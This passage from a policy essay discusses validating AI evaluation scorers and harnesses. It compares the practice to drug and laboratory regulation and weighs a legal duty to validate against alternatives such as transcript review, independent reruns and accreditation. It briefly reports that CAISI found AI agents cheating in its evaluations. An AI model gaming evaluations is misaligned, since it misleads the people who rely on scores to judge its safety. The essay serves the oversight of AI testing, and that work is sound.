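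The companies also choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back may go easy on them. Kerbio was itself an outside laboratory, yet in 12 studies its study directors changed the description or photograph of the tested device at the client's request after testing was finished.

A government laboratory doesn't depend on AI developers for revenue. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give what was then the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The agreements provided for joint research, testing and feedback. They were voluntary, unlike the rules FDA enforces.

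A government laboratory that reruns an evaluation can also expose faults in the developer's harness, but if both use Inspect, they may share the same bug.

### Who may change a scorer, sign for it or withhold a score

A team sometimes has to change a scorer after seeing the result. In the earlier example, correcting the parser showed that the model had reached the threshold of 50 out of 200 tasks. But a team can also reach the wrong conclusion through a series of genuine corrections.

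Suppose the harness reports a score of 51, and the team, which hoped for a lower score, rereads the 51 accepted answers. It finds two that are wrong and fixes the parser, so the score falls to 49. Both corrections are right, but the parser had also rejected three correct answers. Nobody looked for those, and the true score is 52. Drug regulators object to *testing into compliance*, which means repeating a test until it passes. This team ran the test only once, but it stopped looking for errors when it got the result it wanted.

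The people who build an evaluation should be free to propose changes to its scorer, but someone else should choose which answers to reread. That person should choose from both the accepted and the rejected answers, and the experts who mark them shouldn't know the current score. The developer also has to apply the corrected scorer to every answer, not only the disputed ones.

The validation record needs two signatures. The tester signs to confirm that they ran the tests, and a checker who didn't build the scorer signs to confirm that they examined the evidence. If a model wrote part of the scorer, the record should say so, and the tester should use known answers that the model couldn't read while it wrote the code.

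A rejected batch of tablets doesn't reach patients, but a model can still reach the public if checkers withhold its score from the system card. A developer could even use doubts about its harness as an excuse to hide an alarming result. It would be better to let checkers stop the developer from using a score to support a release. The developer would still publish the score, with a description of the fault, but would have to treat the model as if it had reached the threshold until the checkers accepted a result.

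The CEO could presumably still overrule the checkers. The developer could require the CEO to do so in writing and show the document to its outside evaluators. An evaluator with publication rights like METR's could then report the disagreement, which would discourage the CEO from overruling the checkers.

### Builders may fix but not release

Evaluation engineers have reasonable objections to this separation. Few people outside the team that built an evaluation understand its code, and an outsider might not have known where to look for the bug that hid failed scripts in Gilda and Gilda's harness. Evaluations are also already slow, and waiting for approval before every repair would make them slower.

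Builders have less of an advantage over checkers than they used to, because they may not have written the code either. TNW's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company's model now does most of its programming. People can also detect a fault without being able to fix it, as users did with MMLU and DROP.

Most of the delay would disappear if the rule covered only the release of a new version for high-risk use. The builders could repair the harness whenever they liked and use the new version on the training dashboard immediately. They would need somebody else's approval before its scores counted toward a safety decision:

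| Action | Builders | Checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the scorer | At any time | May ask for a repair |
| Use the new version on the training dashboard | Yes | No approval needed |
| Choose the known answers for the final test | No | Yes, and keep them private |
| Use the new version for the threshold test | Only after approval | Approve or reject |
| Let a score support a release | No | Approve or reject |

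The checkers don't need to understand every line to do this. For a parser repair like the one in the example, they would run 59 new known answers, read the eight replies whose marks changed, and recalculate the total. A subject expert could probably finish within a day. The validation record must already contain most of this evidence, so the rule mainly changes who produces or confirms it.

These checks can miss a fault that appears only under unusual conditions, such as the harness recording a crashed script as a success. The builders would need to explain how the system can fail, and the checkers would then choose which failures to cause. They could also borrow the laboratories' arrangement, in which someone may audit any study but their own. The engineers who maintain the cybersecurity and biology harnesses, for example, could check each other's. They would know the common mistakes, but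 each team might go easy on the other if it expected the same in return, so they should report their findings to someone who isn't responsible for the release date.

Urgent security repairs can follow the same rule. The builders would make them without waiting for a signature, but the next threshold score would not count until a checker had approved the repaired version.

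## Whether validation of evaluation software should be required

An AI developer could adopt a rule today that lets the builders repair a scorer but not approve it for a release decision. It could also drop the rule the week a model is due. Whether anyone could object depends on what laws and technical standards already require of evaluation software.

### What existing rules ask

The European Union comes closest to requiring validation by law. Its AI Act sets obligations for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes how to meet them. Developers who sign the code commit to evaluating their riskiest models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Results have internal validity if they are as accurate as science allows in the test setting and "free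 from methodological shortcomings that could undermine the results". A parser that rejects one correct answer in seven would surely count as such a shortcoming.

Under a clause about resources, evaluation teams should have enough engineering support to find and fix "software bugs or model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". But a developer could provide that support without producing evidence that a particular scorer works. Developers can demonstrate reproducibility by securely giving their evaluation code to the EU's AI Office or through a successful peer review.

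The Code also contains an exemption that depends on a harness. Developers normally have to bring in outside evaluators, but not for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on some quick benchmarks. If the parser can't read the new model's style of answer, a more capable model could score low enough to pass this test and so receive less testing. A bad parser shouldn't be enough on its own, because the developer must also have no other reason to think the new model is riskier and must leave a margin for measurement error.

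Signing the Code is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026.

American guidance is voluntary too. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the first public draft of the guidance, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. No final version seems to have followed. *Best Practice* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine national governments and the EU, still links to the draft.

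The International Network's document builds on AI 800-2 and covers the evaluation harness in some detail. It recommends that evaluators number each version of an evaluation, try it on small subsets before a full run, and record the exact version of the code with the logs. It also recommends that automated scoring "should be validated against human judgements on a representative sample". However, the document is written for outside evaluators, and developers testing their own models are not obliged to follow it. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) is also optional.

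ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, has the firmest wording. Under clause 7.11.2, as reproduced in *Control of Data and Information Management*, a laboratory's information management systems "shall be validated for functionality" before the laboratory introduces them. The clause covers software that collects, processes, records, reports, stores or retrieves data, and an evaluation harness does all of these. Changes must be "authorized, documented, and validated before implementation".

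According to the software vendor Datamine, the standard lets a laboratory treat commercially available software as already validated for its intended scope, but the laboratory must validate its own configuration. A team that treated LM Eval the same way would have accepted the harness's faulty call to Math-Verify.

Three US states have laws on the developers of the most advanced models. The California and New York laws typically require developers to assess risks and disclose the results, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois went further on 6 July 2026. Developers there must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate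 Frontier AI* (2026). They apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the threshold for a "large" developer according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

An audit of compliance doesn't necessarily cover the evaluation harness. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists a published safety framework, reports before deployment, and rules on the auditor's access and the publication of results, but doesn't mention evaluation software. If a developer promises in its framework to test its scorers, the auditor can presumably check whether it did. Without such a promise, the auditor may have nothing to check, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

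| Rule | What it asks | Does it reach the harness? | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Rigorous evaluations, with resources to fix bugs | Partly | Developers that sign |
| NIST AI 800-2 and the International Network's guidance | Good practice in running evaluations | Yes | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Validation before use and after changes | Yes | Laboratories that adopt it |
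| California and New York laws | Disclosure of risks and how the developer manages them | Only the result | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit of compliance | Perhaps, through the developer's own framework | Large developers, from 2028 |

One more state law could change this nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are already a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models in those states as well as elsewhere. The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers, so such a law might not last.

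### The case for a duty

Evaluation scores inform release decisions, though how much they matter varies. Under the EU Code, a developer sorts risks into tiers and goes ahead only if it finds them acceptable, and evaluations supply much of the evidence. But Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6's research ability relied mainly on impressions and a staff survey, so validating the evaluation harness would have done little for it.

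Outsiders usually can't see the code that produced a score, so someone who reads the score in a system card has to trust the software. LM Eval and Inspect are public, but the scorer and answer key for a private test of dangerous capabilities are not. METR's six employees inside Anthropic may be able to examine them, and the AI Office may be able to as well if a developer chooses to share them.

Errors can also favor the developer. Rule-based scorers like those Huang and colleagues tested mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which makes a model look safer on a test of dangerous knowledge. A developer that likes the score has little reason to look for the error. Other scorers err by accepting wrong answers.

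Finally, testing takes few resources compared with training. Training a leading model occupies a large data center for weeks or months, while a subject expert can check a parser repair in about a day. The Code of Practice gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, so a two-day check of the scorer would use a tenth of that time. The comparison with training doesn't apply to outside evaluators, who don't train the models. The International Network expects them to "often be resource constrained", so a duty that a large developer would barely notice could put a small evaluator out of business.

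These claims are mostly right, but they establish only that faulty scores can do harm and that developers can afford to check for them. The argument also requires that a *legal duty* would lead developers to find faults they would otherwise miss, and opponents have most reason to doubt this claim.

### The case against

Opponents can argue that a validation requirement could burden AI developers with the kind of paperwork that the validation profession itself criticizes. After decades of practice in medicine, the second edition of GAMP 5, the industry's own guide, warns against tick-box compliance. FDA adopted its least-burdensome approach partly because device makers wanted something better suited to modern software.

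FDA and ISPE kept the duty to validate software and changed only how firms should meet it, but FDA took a long time to make that change. The section of its software guidance that the CSA guidance replaced had stood for 23 years, since 2002. If a legislature wrote poor rules for evaluation software in 2027, developers might still be completing the paperwork for tests that everyone had long since stopped using.

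Many evaluators would add that their work is research. NIST's announcement describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge", so a law passed now would lock in practices that NIST doesn't consider settled. Ordinary laboratories have had this problem with ISO/IEC 17025. *LIMS Selection Guide for ISO/IEC 17025 Laboratories*, from LIMSwiki, reports that small and academic laboratories find the standard hard to adopt, and that it can be painful at first for materials science laboratories because it restrains research and development. Inspect had 11 releases in October 2026, so a laboratory that installed each one and followed clause 7.11.2 would have had to validate its harness about every three days.

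A team can avoid this by keeping one version of the software for its threshold test. That doesn't work for researchers developing the test's replacement, who may rewrite the scorer daily. If they had to validate the software for their experiments too, they would probably run fewer of them, and the field would be slower to get better tests.

Another objection is that the word "validated" would make people trust scores too much. About 16% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified turned out to be seriously flawed, despite its reassuring name. A validated harness would invite a similar mistake, because correct code can still run a bad test. Developers could state the intended use and software version next to the word, as FDA's sample record does, but readers drop such details, as they did with the ARC-AGI-3 scores.

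The strongest objection to the comparison with medicine is that AI evaluators, unlike drug makers, don't repeat a stable process. Suppose it takes 10 person-days to validate a piece of software. That works out to about 10 minutes per batch for a factory that uses it for 500 batches, but two and a half days per release for a developer that uses it for four model releases. Some of the developer's validation evidence also goes out of date with each release because the new model writes differently.

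Animal-testing laboratories are a better comparison than factories on this point. Their studies differ from one another, yet a quality assurance unit still has to check each one, and it uses the same method every time. An evaluation team could likewise keep one procedure for testing parsers and collect new answers for each model. This would still take more work per use than validation does in a factory, but a single release decision may also affect far more people than a batch of tablets.

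### What nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have measured how many wrong scores requiring validation would prevent. Zhao and colleagues counted reported faults but didn't compare validated harnesses with unvalidated ones. The known-answer test that exposed LM Eval's faulty call to Math-Verify took little effort, and the researchers ran it without any legal duty to do so. Earlier users who didn't run the test might have found a way to satisfy a legal duty without it.

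Medicine doesn't supply the missing evidence, because FDA's warning letters can't show how many defects the controls stopped at other firms. There is nearly as little evidence on cost. LIMSwiki mentions cost as a barrier to laboratory standards in several regions, but that is little help in estimating the cost of testing a parser.

Without such evidence, people can still work out what they would have to believe to support a requirement. If validating a threshold scorer takes 10 person-days and has a 1% chance of preventing a wrong release decision, preventing one such decision takes 1,000 person-days on average, or more than four years of one person's work. At 10%, it takes 100 person-days. Someone who thinks that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards could cause a disaster will consider either amount of work justified, but someone who expects other safeguards to catch the problem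 may reject both.

Researchers could narrow the disagreement with an experiment. They could plant the same faults in copies of a harness, ask some teams to follow a validation procedure, and give other teams the same number of hours to check the harness however they like. Without equal hours, the experiment might only show that people find more faults when they spend longer looking.

### What the alternatives can detect

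Some people who accept that scores need checking would prefer alternatives to validation, each of which would catch different faults. Developers could publish their code and transcripts, an independent team could rerun the evaluation, or an accreditation body could assess the laboratory.

Transcripts are the best place to find a broken parser, because a reader can see that a correct answer was marked wrong. AI tools can help review long transcripts. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the center used such tools to find and fix cases of cheating in its own evaluations, and recommends them for detecting other measurement problems. The International Network advises evaluators to compare the tools' findings with human labels, so the tools need validation too.

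But publication can spoil a test. Scale AI keeps the data for its 600-question chemistry benchmark private, and its policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Transcripts of a dangerous-capability test may also contain the dangerous answers. A developer could show this material only to a regulator or a few approved readers, but then fewer people would look for faults.

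Governments already do some independent testing. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. In July, NIST launched another program, which tests models on private datasets submitted by outside experts. It starts with models that handle images and text in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The program scores all models the same way, which makes their results easier to compare, but a fault in the scoring could affect every model and might not show up in a comparison.

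Running an evaluation again is also surprisingly weak at finding a modest parser fault. In the example of the 200 dangerous tasks, the parser lowered the score from 28% to 24%. Suppose a second team runs the same tasks once with a perfect parser. With the variation assumed earlier, chance alone gives each run a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{200}}\approx2.2\text{ points},$$

so the difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. Two runs with perfect parsers would differ by four points or more about a fifth of the time, and the teams could reasonably put the gap down to luck. With five attempts per task in both runs, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1.4 points and a four-point gap becomes suspicious. If the second team instead re-scored the first team's stored answers with its own parser, chance would play no part. It would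 see the eight disputed answers immediately.

A second run is better at finding faults that the transcripts don't show. If a hosting company ignores the reasoning-effort setting, the developer's log may still list the requested setting, but a second run on another host will probably produce a different score.

Accreditation is a less direct check on evaluation scores. The US accreditation body ANAB explains that customers and regulators use ISO/IEC 17025 to recognize competent laboratories, and that the shared standard helps countries accept each other's results. That would help AI developers who now face separate evaluators in several countries. Assessors can find that a laboratory has no known-answer tests or changes its software without approval, but they are unlikely to find a specific bug, such as a parser that can't read a dollar sign. Accreditation is also not a full alternative to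 a validation requirement, because ISO/IEC 17025 itself includes one.

| Fault | Code and transcripts | Independent re-run | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser rejects correct answers | Yes, if somebody reads the rejected ones | Only with a different parser and enough attempts | Finds missing tests, not the fault |
| Hidden choice of prompt or scoring rule | Yes | Shows that scores differ, but not always why | Finds missing records |
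| Crashed script counts as a success | Perhaps, if the log records the crash | Yes, if the second harness handles crashes correctly | Finds that nobody tested for crashes |
| Host ignores a setting | Rarely | Yes, through another host | Unlikely |
| Wrong answer key | Yes, if readers can see the tasks | No, if both teams use the same key | Perhaps, through its checks on methods |

Publishing the code and transcripts covers the most rows in the table, but every "yes" in that column depends on somebody reading them. A validation requirement would make a named person responsible for reading them.

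### A duty for thresholds and submissions only

An intermediate proposal would require validation only for scores that determine whether a threshold is met or that appear in a regulatory submission. The developer would have to state the score's intended use, test the scorer on known answers and planted failures, read a sample of the rejected answers, and get approval from someone who didn't build the scorer. Training dashboards, research prototypes and most scores in launch announcements would be exempt.

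Both triggers already exist in some form. Under the EU Code, developers define risk tiers in advance and send the AI Office a report on each model before release. In Illinois, a developer could include the duty to validate evaluation software in its own safety framework, and auditors could check it from 2028. The duty should also cover scores that determine whether a model gets a more thorough test, such as scores on the quick benchmarks in the EU exemption. Otherwise, a faulty parser could cause a model to skip the validated test.

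This narrower duty addresses several of the objections. Researchers could keep changing experimental scorers every day. The paperwork would cover a handful of scores instead of hundreds, and threshold tests are among the evaluations a developer is most likely to repeat from one model to the next. A small outside evaluator might still struggle to afford validation, but the developer that relies on its score could pay for it. However, readers could still mistake a validated score for proof that the test measures what matters.

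The proposal's main weakness is that developers could avoid it by saying that no single score decided the release and that their experts considered the evidence as a whole. Sometimes this would be true, as it largely was for Anthropic's judgment of Opus 4.6's research ability. To discourage the excuse, the duty could apply to any score that a developer cites in support of a release, even if it doesn't call the score a threshold.

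The developer might then leave inconvenient scores out of its submission. The International Network considers it best practice to *preregister* an evaluation, which means writing down and approving the planned experiments before testing the model. If developers had to give regulators that plan in advance, regulators could ask about any planned score missing from the submission.
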